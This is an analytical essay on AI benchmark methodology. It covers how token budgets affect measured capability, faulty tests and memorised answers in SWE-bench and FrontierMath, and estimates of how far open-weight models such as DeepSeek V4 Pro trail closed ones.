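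Most of the difference comes from the starting point. One million tokens is close to the bottom of the usual range for both benchmarks, while the paper starts from the top of that range, 7.3 million for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. Nearly all of the gain from larger budgets has appeared by 16 million tokens, so a test that stops at 1 million misses much of it.

The 25% is also probably a relative increase, not 25 percentage points. AISI reports a similar increase of 22% for Humanity's Last Exam between 1 and 5 million tokens. If that figure averages the same models as the paper, it can't be in percentage points, because the paper's gain over the wider range from 64,000 to 5 million tokens was only 11.9 points. On the two software benchmarks, the models' final success rate averaged about 66%, so a 25% relative increase would be a gain of about 13 points.

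Whether a published software score is too low depends on the limit set for the test, such as a cap on turns or time, and most publishers don't state it. The claim that benchmarks systematically understate capability is too strong for SWE-Bench Pro at 250 turns but about right for TerminalBench with a short time limit.

The size of the error also differs between models. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones generally kept improving. Across most of the benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently, though not always with fewer tokens. A fixed budget can therefore hide part of the progress between generations as well as part of each model's capability. However, according to AISI, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

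### Why a cap matters most on long tasks

The effect is clearest in cybersecurity. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes an earlier study with Irregular, a security company, in which models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose by about the same number of points each time the budget doubled. Before November 2025, many models stopped making progress early because they lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes, so evaluators missed little by setting a modest limit.

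AISI's explanation is that tasks which take people longer also take models more tokens. AISI compared 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, and found the fewest tokens that any model had needed to solve each one. The fitted relationship is a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human working time)ᵖ, with p between about 0.7 and 1.0

Suppose p is 1 and a task needs a million tokens for each hour a person would take. A cap of 2.5 million tokens leaves enough for a two-hour task but stops a ten-hour task a quarter of the way through, however well the model is doing. The cap cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tasks determine a time horizon. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

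Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' 80% time horizon on the cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14, which is nearly three doublings. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months under the smaller budget. At that pace, the same increase would have taken about 13 months.

The measured pace of progress also depends on the token budget. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A trend 60% steeper would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9 months, though this is only an illustration because the 4.7-month figure covers a longer period. Two evaluators could test the same models on the same tasks with different token budgets and disagree substantially about how fast AI is advancing.

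The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task in the set takes 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more. AISI had earlier explained that without the 2.5-million-token cap, models succeed so often that it can't calculate a time horizon. It keeps the cap for this reason and to compare models over time, but acknowledges that the cap understates what they can do. The later estimate at 50 million tokens comes from a curve fitted with a penalty on extreme values and extended beyond AISI's longest task. The horizon clearly gets longer with more tokens, but the estimate is too imprecise to favor 14 hours much over 10 or 20.

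The time a task takes a human is also only a loose guide to the tokens a model needs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens. If models failed only because they ran out of tokens, a power of 1.0 or less would imply that 20 times more tokens lengthen the horizon by a factor of at least 20, but it lengthened by a factor of seven. The shortage of long tasks may explain some of this difference, and models presumably also fail for ordinary reasons, such as not finding the weakness in a system.

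The power law may also be inaccurate. AISI's rule of thumb is that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week of work billions. By that rule, token use rises considerably faster with task length than AISI's fitted power law predicts. AISI says its full analysis is forthcoming.

### Credit for any correct answer

These gains come from tests run under favorable conditions. In half of the attempts on the five main benchmarks, the model was told whether each answer was right and could try again if it wasn't. A model doesn't get that feedback when someone asks it a hard chemistry question.

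Telling models whether their answers were right made a large difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where the gain beyond the usual token budget was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. On FrontierMath the gains were 11.9 and 11.4 points, so feedback made little difference there.

Even the figures without feedback count it as a success when a model gives a correct answer and later replaces it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks, and fell furthest on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then made it worse. On SWE-Bench Pro, models that found a correct answer generally kept it.

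This weakens the case for larger budgets less when the user can check an answer. An attacker knows when a break-in has worked, and a programmer can run tests, so giving credit for any success is fairly realistic for the cyber tasks and for some software work. It isn't realistic for a patient or a scholar with an open question, because they would have to pick one answer out of several, and a model that produced the right one somewhere along the way may be of no use to them.

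Choosing between a model's answers can go badly wrong, but it worked well on programming problems in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five cheap models extra computation on 350 tasks and counted every step towards the total, including the choice between answers. On 100 programming problems, each model wrote two programs and kept the one that passed more of the examples published with the problem. Compared with answering once, this turned 31 failures into successes and no successes into failures.

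With a larger budget, each model wrote three programs and then chose one itself. This gained 18 successes but lost 61, and average accuracy fell by 8.6 points, mainly because the models often failed to return a usable choice. When Yang and colleagues kept the first available program in those cases, accuracy instead rose by 3.6 points with the same amount of computation. An evaluator who saw only the original result would have concluded that more computation makes these models worse at programming.

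Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) had two open models work through 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, using set numbers of reasoning tokens. If a model was about to finish early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. The better model's accuracy rose from 28.2% with 500 tokens to 55.8% with 12,000, then fell slightly to 54.9% with 16,000. Beyond about 7,000 tokens, the model abandoned correct answers more often than it corrected wrong ones. In one case, it correctly counted 220 arrangements, then rechecked its work and changed the answer to 198.

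The final drop is less than one problem out of 60, so it's weak evidence of a decline. The models were also fairly small and older, and the instruction to keep going was artificial. Zhou and colleagues report similar declines when the model wrote at length without being told to, but models also write more about problems they find hard. The evidence for levelling off is stronger than the evidence for a decline. But AISI's experiment could not have detected a decline of this kind, because its scoring still counts a correct answer after the model has abandoned it.

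### Spending until scores level off

Some researchers think evaluators should keep increasing the token budget until the score stops rising. Joel Becker and a co-author at METR argue in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that AI systems rarely get "adequate" labour in tests, which they define as enough tokens for performance to level off or, for readers who care about cost, enough that their cost matches what a person would charge for the same task.

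Their main example is RE-Bench, METR's set of open-ended problems in machine-learning research. Scores kept rising as the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1-preview, made more attempts. The researchers had expected that the models would soon stop improving, because the problems seemed far beyond them. Counting only the best of many attempts is fair on RE-Bench because the model can see its score while it works. Single long attempts tended to level off, so the improvement came from starting over.

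Becker and his co-author see the same problem in other tests. On PostTrainBench, where a model has ten hours to improve another model, some systems stopped on their own after two to four hours, even though longer runs tended to do better. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, a run costs a few dollars at most, while a person would need several hours to do the same work. They don't blame benchmark builders, because running many attempts at many tasks gets expensive.

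A newer result supports them. *AutoDataBench* (2026) measures how well AI agents write training tasks for another model. The agents did poorly with the default limit of 45 minutes. When one of them, Kimi K3, had 180 minutes on the same 24 benchmark tasks, its score rose from 0.184 to 0.541. The training tasks it wrote had to be neither too easy nor too hard for the other model, and it could get the difficulty right only by running that model on a draft and adjusting, which takes time. It improved most in the area where it had done worst with 45 minutes, so the shorter test was also a poor guide to its strengths and weaknesses.

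In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at a 2026 machine-learning conference, the AI researcher Noam Brown proposes that evaluators publish a curve of performance against computation instead of a single score. He also proposes changing benchmarks and developers' safety frameworks to account for realistic use at high budgets. McFadyen and colleagues recommend similar changes, and add that evaluators should compare generations of models at equal budgets over a wide range. With a curve, nobody has to choose the right budget beforehand. Readers can check performance at the budgets relevant to them, such as high budgets for a government worried about well-funded attackers or low ones for a small firm.

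But such curves are easy to misread. Toby Ord points out in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that they usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each step to the right multiplies the cost. A straight rising line therefore means that each additional point scored costs more than the last, even though it looks like steady progress.

FrontierMath scores rise by about 12 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, so at that rate a gain of 24 points takes a hundred times as many tokens. AISI gives the hypothetical case of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If the trend continued, raising the success rate by another 25 points would take 1.25 billion tokens per attempt. AISI's runs at its limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so each of these attempts would cost roughly $250, and an evaluation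 needs many attempts.

Ord also notes that just trying again and again produces the same kind of straight line, so a rising line doesn't show that a model is using its time well. He would be more impressed by a steeper line, or by one that levels off at a higher score. His example of a steeper line is the human experts' line on RE-Bench, the benchmark that Becker's argument relies on.

This doesn't refute Becker, because a fast-rising cost may still be small compared with a person's pay. McFadyen and colleagues list a cost limit of about $80 for a run of The Last Ones, which Mythos Preview completed in 6 of 10 attempts. At $80 an attempt, each success would cost about $133, which is very little for 20 hours of an expert's work, though Mythos Preview's true cost may well have been higher. Irregular suggests using the cost per success to choose a budget. This cost is high when the budget is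 too small for the model to succeed, falls as the model starts to succeed, and rises again once the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that will fail anyway.

Running a weaker model with extra computation can also cost more than using a better model, and give worse results. On the mathematics problems that Yang and colleagues used, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap model, got 76.7% right at about 5 cents a problem. With up to four times the budget, it reached 86.7% at about 18 cents. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, answered once and got 95.0% at about 10 cents. Similarly, *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a test of designing the physical layout of analogue circuits, reports a score of 0.75 for GPT-6 Astra with 11.2 million tokens per task and 0.48 for the open model GLM-5.3 with 34.5 million. GLM-5.3 used about three times as many tokens, so a smaller budget can't explain its lower score.

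*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to find where agents level off. It gave four commercial coding agents, including Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.8, up to 100 million tokens to work on 14 problems that have no known best answer, such as packing shapes tightly or making a program run faster. Raw scores on such problems aren't comparable, so the researchers used Elo ratings, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

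Elo ratings can measure the gain from a larger token budget. If one person makes ten independent attempts at a problem and another makes one attempt with the same method, each of the eleven attempts is equally likely to be the best. The first person therefore wins with odds of ten to one, which is a lead of 400 Elo points. So repeated fresh starts gain 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, whatever the problem. An agent that learns from its earlier work should gain more.

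At small budgets, several agents gained more from continuing a session than from starting afresh. All of them kept improving up to 100 million tokens, but by then each would have gained more from fresh starts. On one packing problem, Liu and colleagues split 100 million tokens among three separate sessions, which beat a single long session by 264 points, enough to win about 82% of comparisons. The three sessions beat ten shorter ones by even more. So an evaluator who waits for one long attempt to level off will still understate what an agent could achieve with the same tokens, much as Becker's team found on RE-Bench.

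Liu and colleagues also compared agents with people in programming contests that last for days. The agents' scores levelled off within a day, while the strongest contestants improved faster as they came to understand the problem and eventually overtook the agents. A test that stopped after a few hours would have ranked the agents above the best humans, overstating AI capability in this comparison.

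## SWE-bench: faulty tests, leaked answers and rejected patches

Many problems in SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known tests of AI programming, have tests that mark correct answers as wrong, and a model can't overcome this by using more tokens. Other faults raise scores. Models have seen some of the answers in training, and the tests accept code that the software projects' maintainers would reject.

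### How hidden tests score a patch

Each SWE-bench problem comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects. A user had reported an issue, such as a bug, and a developer had fixed it with a patch, a set of changes to the code. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own patch.

The model never sees the tests. Some fail on the old code and should pass once a patch fixes the issue. Others already pass and check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit for a problem only if its patch passes every test.

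Developers often write such tests to check their own fix, so another correct fix may fail them. This was a known weakness of the original SWE-bench, released in 2023. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the benchmark's problems, three engineers to each, and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified in 2024.

### OpenAI's audit

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tests caused the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

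In 49 of these, the tests require details that a correct patch doesn't need. For example, the tests for one problem from pylint, a code-checking tool, import a function named `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions this name, so a patch that does the same job under a different function name fails. In another 26, the tests check for things that the issue doesn't ask for. One patch to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three bugs at once, and the tests cover all three, but the issue given to the model describes only one. The other seven have assorted faults.

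The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, and models are more likely to fail a problem if its tests reject correct answers. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the full 500, a minimum that assumes the other 362 have no such faults. That is still well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Choosing problems by failure also made the audit unlikely to find tests that are too lenient, because models pass those.

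OpenAI also checked for contamination, which is hard to avoid when the problems come from public code that AI developers use for training. It had GPT-5 prompt three models about each problem for up to 15 turns, varying the prompts to draw out memorized details. All three reproduced the original patch or the exact wording of the issue for some problems. GPT-5.2 wrote one patch after being shown one line of the issue, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash gave details of both the issue and the fix when given only a problem's ID.

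These examples establish that the models were trained on some of the answers, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 500 problems the models had memorized, and a model may have memorized a fix that it could have worked out anyway. The stronger evidence that memorization raised scores is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, require an option called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added an option with this name in about version 4.1. An experienced Django programmer might know that too, so even this solution may have come from general knowledge of Django rather than a leaked answer.

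OpenAI concludes that higher scores on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful improvement in real programming. OpenAI isn't neutral, since Anthropic's models had led the benchmark for most of its history, but it also reported the problem in its own model.

### One score, several explanations

Suppose that 50 of the 500 problems have tests that reject every correct patch except the original one. A model that solves all the others, and has memorised nothing, scores 90%. If it has also memorised the original patch for half of the faulty problems, it scores 95%, although it is no better at programming. In general,

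score = (1 − f)p + fm

where f is the share of problems that are faulty, p is the model's success rate on the sound ones, and m is the share of the faulty ones that it passes by reproducing the expected patch. Very different models can get the same score:

| Sound problems solved (of 450) | Faulty problems passed (of 50) | Score | Success rate on sound problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 0 | 90% | 100% |
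| 425 | 25 | 90% | 94.4% |
| 400 | 50 | 90% | 88.9% |

The score is 10 points too low for the model in the top row and about one point too high for the model in the bottom row. An analyst who knows that 10% of the problems are faulty still can't calculate p from the score, because the equation has a second unknown. A model may also have seen the answers to sound problems, which can raise p above its success rate on new ones. To separate these effects, an analyst needs the results for each problem, and then has to repair the tests or write new problems.

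Faulty tests alone can't explain recent scores. R&D World (2026) has a table of results from developers' own documents, which lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 88.6% on SWE-bench Verified and Claude Mythos 5 at 95.5%. Even if every problem they failed was one of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers found faulty, Opus 4.8 must have passed at least 25 of the 82 and Mythos 5 about 60. The models may have memorized some of the answers. But a model can also guess the right function name from a project's conventions, and the reviewers may have been too strict in calling some problems impossible.

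### What maintainers would accept

A patch can pass every test and still not be good enough to use. In an open-source project, contributors propose patches through pull requests (PRs), and a maintainer reads each one and decides whether to merge it into the official code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by AI models and 47 by people. The AI patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems and came from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written which patch.

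The projects had already merged all 47 human patches, but the reviewers accepted only 68% of them, so some rejections reflect differences of opinion between maintainers. METR adjusts for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If a model attempts 100 problems, passes the tests on 60 and has 24 patches accepted, its adjusted acceptance rate is 24%/0.68, or about 35%, which is 25 points below its test score.

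METR's average gap was close to the one in this example, at 24.2 points (standard error 2.7), or 34.9 points without the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not be merged. Becker and his co-author give this as their reason for using "many" in the title instead of "most", which Becker originally suggested.

Reviewers could reject a patch for poor code quality, for breaking other code, or for failing to fix the issue. Poor quality includes long-winded code and ignoring the project's conventions, and GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than Anthropic's models. The other two reasons are more serious because they mean the tests passed code that didn't work properly. Fussiness about final details doesn't seem to explain the gap, since the models' scores were still only about half of their test scores when METR counted a patch as a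 success if the reviewer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable.

The gap varied by project. It was 18 points for scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), 23 for Sphinx (a documentation generator) and 43 for pytest (a testing tool). Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so much of the difference could be due to that reviewer being strict.

METR also converted both sets of results into 50% time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant being accepted by the maintainers. Both estimates are uncertain because the problems cover a narrow range of lengths. The evidence that the gap is growing is weak. Acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was smaller and statistically insignificant among models that had been the best of their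 time.

METR does not claim that the gap shows a limit on what the models can do. The models had one attempt at each problem and no chance to revise after a review, whereas human developers usually get comments and try again. METR expects that better prompts would fix many of the quality problems. The reviewers also lacked the automatic checks that normally run on a new patch, and they may have recognised some of the human patches, which would make the baseline too high. However, METR asked reviewers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models because real projects usually require tests. Models released since Claude Sonnet 4.5 may do better.

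So the test score overstates how much finished work these models produced in one attempt. The score is less misleading for a programmer who will send a patch back with comments, although the time this takes also matters. METR thinks the gap between test scores and finished work makes it slightly less surprising that AI tools slowed experienced developers in its early 2025 trial.

METR found less evidence than OpenAI that the tests reject correct patches. In its study, maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid patches for only one issue. With so few issues, the true share of issues with wrongly rejected patches could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 19%, and METR didn't pick the patches at random. The two studies also measured different things, because OpenAI's engineers judged whether the tests would reject a correct patch, while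 METR's maintainers judged whether the patches that failed were any good. A faulty test doesn't lower a model's score if the model's patch is bad anyway.

### SWE-bench Pro

In February, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. In OpenAI's checks, it also had much less contamination, and no model could reproduce a complete patch from it. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after a similar audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken.

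An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then ran the tests and read the code for these tasks, and a researcher who checked their findings judged 200 to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Human engineers, five to a task, put the number at 249 (34.1%). They didn't review the 445 tasks the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher.

The best score on these tasks had nevertheless risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score above 70%. The model that scored 80.3% failed only 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 of the tasks that the agents judged broken and at least 105 of those that the engineers judged broken.

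Part of the explanation is that "broken" includes faults that make a task too easy to pass as well as faults that make it too hard. Some tests are too strict, and some prompts are misleading or leave out requirements. Other tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. The agents' review found this to be the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark (about 30 tasks), and the engineers found it in 9.4% (about 69). Even if a model passed every task with a lenient test, it would still have passed at least 26 or 36 tasks with other faults, depending on whose count is right. These other faults evidently make a task harder but not always impossible. The audit doesn't establish whether the 80.3% is too high or too low overall.

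Scale, the company behind SWE-bench Pro, released a checked version with 642 public tasks in September, according to Morph, a software vendor. That is 89 fewer than before, but OpenAI's estimate implies about 219 broken tasks, so Scale has presumably repaired many of them or disagrees with OpenAI about which ones are broken. Morph also lists three figures that could each be mistaken for the best SWE-bench Pro score: 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 as reported by its developer, 61.5% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 in Scale's own public test, and 51.5% for Muse Spark 1.1 on private code. These scores differ because of the software around the model and the choice of tasks, as well as the models themselves. Larger token budgets made little difference to scores on this benchmark in AISI's tests.

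### FrontierMath's corrected answers

FrontierMath is a clearer case of a test that understated capability. Its problems have definite answers, so there is no dispute about style, and most are unpublished. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to part of it, so contamination is possible for OpenAI's own models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports a review, completed in June 2026, that corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12 more, together 42% of the original set. In Tier 4, the hardest part, 19 of the 50 problems were faulty.

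After the correction, models generally scored higher but their rankings stayed much the same, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). This would be expected if the faults mostly caused right answers to be marked wrong. If they always did, and were unrelated to the difficulty of the problems, a model's score on the old Tier 4 would be 62% of its true success rate. The ranking would not change, but a model that could solve 88% of the problems would score about 55%, a loss of 33 points, while one that could solve 10% would score about 6%, a loss of four.

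An earlier repair shows the same effect on a small scale. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 Epoch found one problem with a faulty grader and another with a faulty statement. GPT-5.2 Pro had already solved the first, and it solved the second once Epoch had corrected it. Together these added about four points to its score on the 48 private problems. Weaker models gained nothing from the regrading because they hadn't found the right answer. Wrong answer keys therefore lower scores more as models improve, and can make progress look slower than it is.

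Comparing scores from before and after the correction has the opposite problem. OpenAI reported 39.6% for GPT-5.5 Pro on the old Tier 4, and Epoch reported 88% for Claude Fable 5 on the new one. Under the same rough assumptions, 39.6% on the old test is equivalent to about 64% on the new one, so about half of the apparent 48-point improvement would come from fixing the test. The true proportion could be quite different, because not every fault would have made a right answer impossible.

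### When the best models reach the top

Correcting a test also leaves less room for improvement. Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4's 41 private problems, so it had only about five left to gain. By the end of September, GPT-6.1 Sol had scored 100%, according to LLM Reference, which republishes Epoch AI's data. A model that solves problems of this kind 93% of the time would still get all 41 right in about one run in twenty, so a perfect score doesn't prove perfect reliability. It also doesn't show how the model would do on harder problems.

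SWE-bench Verified is nearly as saturated. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, last updated in September 2026, lists Claude Opus 5 first at 97.0%, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%. First and third place are four problems apart out of 500. A gap that small could easily be due to chance, so the ranking means very little. Vals has stopped running the benchmark on new models.

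Saturation and faulty tests also make each other worse. As models solve nearly all of the sound problems, the remaining differences between their scores depend more and more on the faulty ones. A model that has memorized the original patches can then score higher than one that programs better but hasn't memorized them.

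## DeepSeek V4 and the gap between open and closed models

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 as an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run it. The most capable models are closed, and people can use them only through services that the developer controls. Researchers usually express this gap as a lag, the time since a closed model first did as well as the best open model does now. Estimates of V4 Pro's lag range from about two to eight months, and much of the difference comes from the choice of tests.

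### Four months or six on Epoch's index

On the ECI, Epoch AI finds that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), since January 2026. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch takes the highest-scoring open model released so far and looks for the last date on which the leading model wasn't significantly better. To allow for noise, it recalculates the index on many random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counts the open model as having caught up if it scores higher than the leading model in at least 5% of them.

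That rule favors open models, because one that is probably a bit worse than a closed model still counts as its equal. When Epoch requires a strictly higher score, the lag is six months. That also fits better with the 8-point gap, since the frontier has been rising by roughly 13 to 16 points a year.

Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April, illustrates the strict rule. It scores 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025), so it was at least five months behind at release. The lag then grew by a day every day until a better open model appeared.

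Epoch AI had estimated an average lag of 3.5 months for January 2023 to October 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months, so the newer figure is not clear evidence that the lag has changed. The lag also varied a lot during that period. In 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, an open model, briefly matched the best closed model on the index.

### Public and held-out tests

Epoch warns that its estimate may be too low, partly because open models tend to do worse on held-out benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, a study by the team that runs the WeirdML test, measures this difference using about 110 data points from nine public benchmarks and eight held-out ones. Open models are 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the held-out ones.

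The study sets score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart. It then measures the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 crossed the same ones on 20 January 2025, a lag of about 4.3 months.

The researchers date that lag to January 2025, when the open model caught up. If they dated it to September 2024, they would be measuring how long a new closed model keeps its lead, and nobody can know that for today's models yet. The estimate excludes thresholds that no open model has crossed.

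This way of dating can give one model several different lags. A reader asked why one data point put Kimi K2.5 ten months behind when it seemed closer to the frontier. The researchers replied that a ten-month gap had existed at that threshold until K2.5 closed it, so the gap counts, even though K2.5 also crossed higher thresholds with shorter gaps. They agreed that V4 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, would probably produce one lag of five months and another of eight or nine.

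The study averages the lag over all the thresholds a model has just crossed, which gives a longer lag than Epoch's method of looking only at the model's current level. So the study's 8 to 10 months can't be compared directly with Epoch's four months. The study's comparison of public with held-out tests is more reliable, because it uses the same method for both.

Even there, the public and held-out tests differ in more than whether their questions were published. Six of the nine public benchmarks use at least some scores reported by developers or other outsiders, perhaps with favourable settings. On Humanity's Last Exam, every threshold that an open model was first to cross depends on a self-reported score. Scores on each held-out test come mostly from a single evaluator. The two groups also cover different skills, since all three of the study's reasoning tests are held out. Some of the extra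 four months may therefore come from who ran the tests and what the tests measured.

The data also depend on judgement, because few benchmarks test every important model. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 decide whether a model missing from a benchmark would probably have crossed each threshold first. They overruled it in several cases, always to keep data it had rejected.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

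The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five subjects. CAISI (2026) concludes that V4 Pro performs about as well as GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier. According to CAISI, V4 Pro appears about as capable in DeepSeek's own evaluations as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old at the time.

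Two of CAISI's tests were held out: PortBench and the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2. In PortBench, which CAISI built itself, a model has to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language.

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (held out) | Software | 78% | 60% | 44% |
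| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 71% | 46% | 32% (partly estimated) |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

V4 Pro matches or beats Opus 4.6 on nearly all the public science and mathematics tests, as DeepSeek's evaluations would suggest, but trails it by 16 and 17 points on the two held-out tests. Tuning to public tests could explain this pattern, but so could the fact that the mathematics tests are close to saturated. V4 Pro also trails Opus 4.6 by 14 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public, so it may be weaker at long tasks and unfamiliar puzzles whether or not they are public.

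CAISI combines the results with a statistical model much like the one behind the ECI, but applies it to single tasks instead of whole benchmarks and uses the same slope for every task. On its capability scale, 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scores 800 (±28) and GPT-5.5 scores 1,260 (±28), a gap of 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds are 3^(460/200), or about 12.5, times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance. The tripling is a rounded figure. Under CAISI's later definition, in which 400 points multiply the odds by ten, the ratio is about 14.

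The benchmark scores look much closer together than that. On PortBench, 78% and 44% differ by a factor of only 4.5 in odds, because a benchmark mixes tasks of different difficulty. Suppose V4 Pro has a 1% chance of solving each task in one third of a test, a 50% chance in another third and a 99% chance in the rest. If GPT-5.5's odds on each task are 12.5 times better, its success rates are 11%, 93% and 99.9%. The average score rises from 50% to 68%, which only about doubles the odds, because the same improvement in odds raises the success rate much less on tasks that V4 Pro nearly always fails or nearly always solves.

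CAISI's choice of tests is open to criticism. CAISI gives each subject equal weight. If that applies to the nine tests in the table, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond together make up two fifths of the result, while the three mathematics tests, on which V4 Pro does best, share one fifth. CAISI also developed PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, and as a US agency comparing American with Chinese models, it has an interest in the outcome. But it committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results.

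The gap is much smaller on a different mix of tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a tracking page based on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, puts V4 Pro 2.2 months behind, level with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

CAISI compares the best American models with the best Chinese ones, and its figure is less of an outlier beside Epoch AI's estimates of the same gap. Epoch finds that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months on the ECI since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. For part of that time, the best open models were American.

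In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that the open model, released in June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. That suggests a lag of six months instead of eight, but the lag may not have shrunk, because the GLM-5.2 results don't include ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's worst tests. The developer's claims were again more flattering. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but it scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8.

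### Cybersecurity

Security agencies care about the lag because it is roughly how long they have to prepare before anyone can download a model with today's best hacking skills. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AISI tested V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it, and CAISI's separate cyber tests gave the same result. In 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

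Both models were further behind on The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of nearly seven months. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best model at such tasks even when it came out. AISI has few simulated networks, so it treats this as weaker evidence. It also can't tell whether the models got stuck on a particular step or lost track of a long plan.

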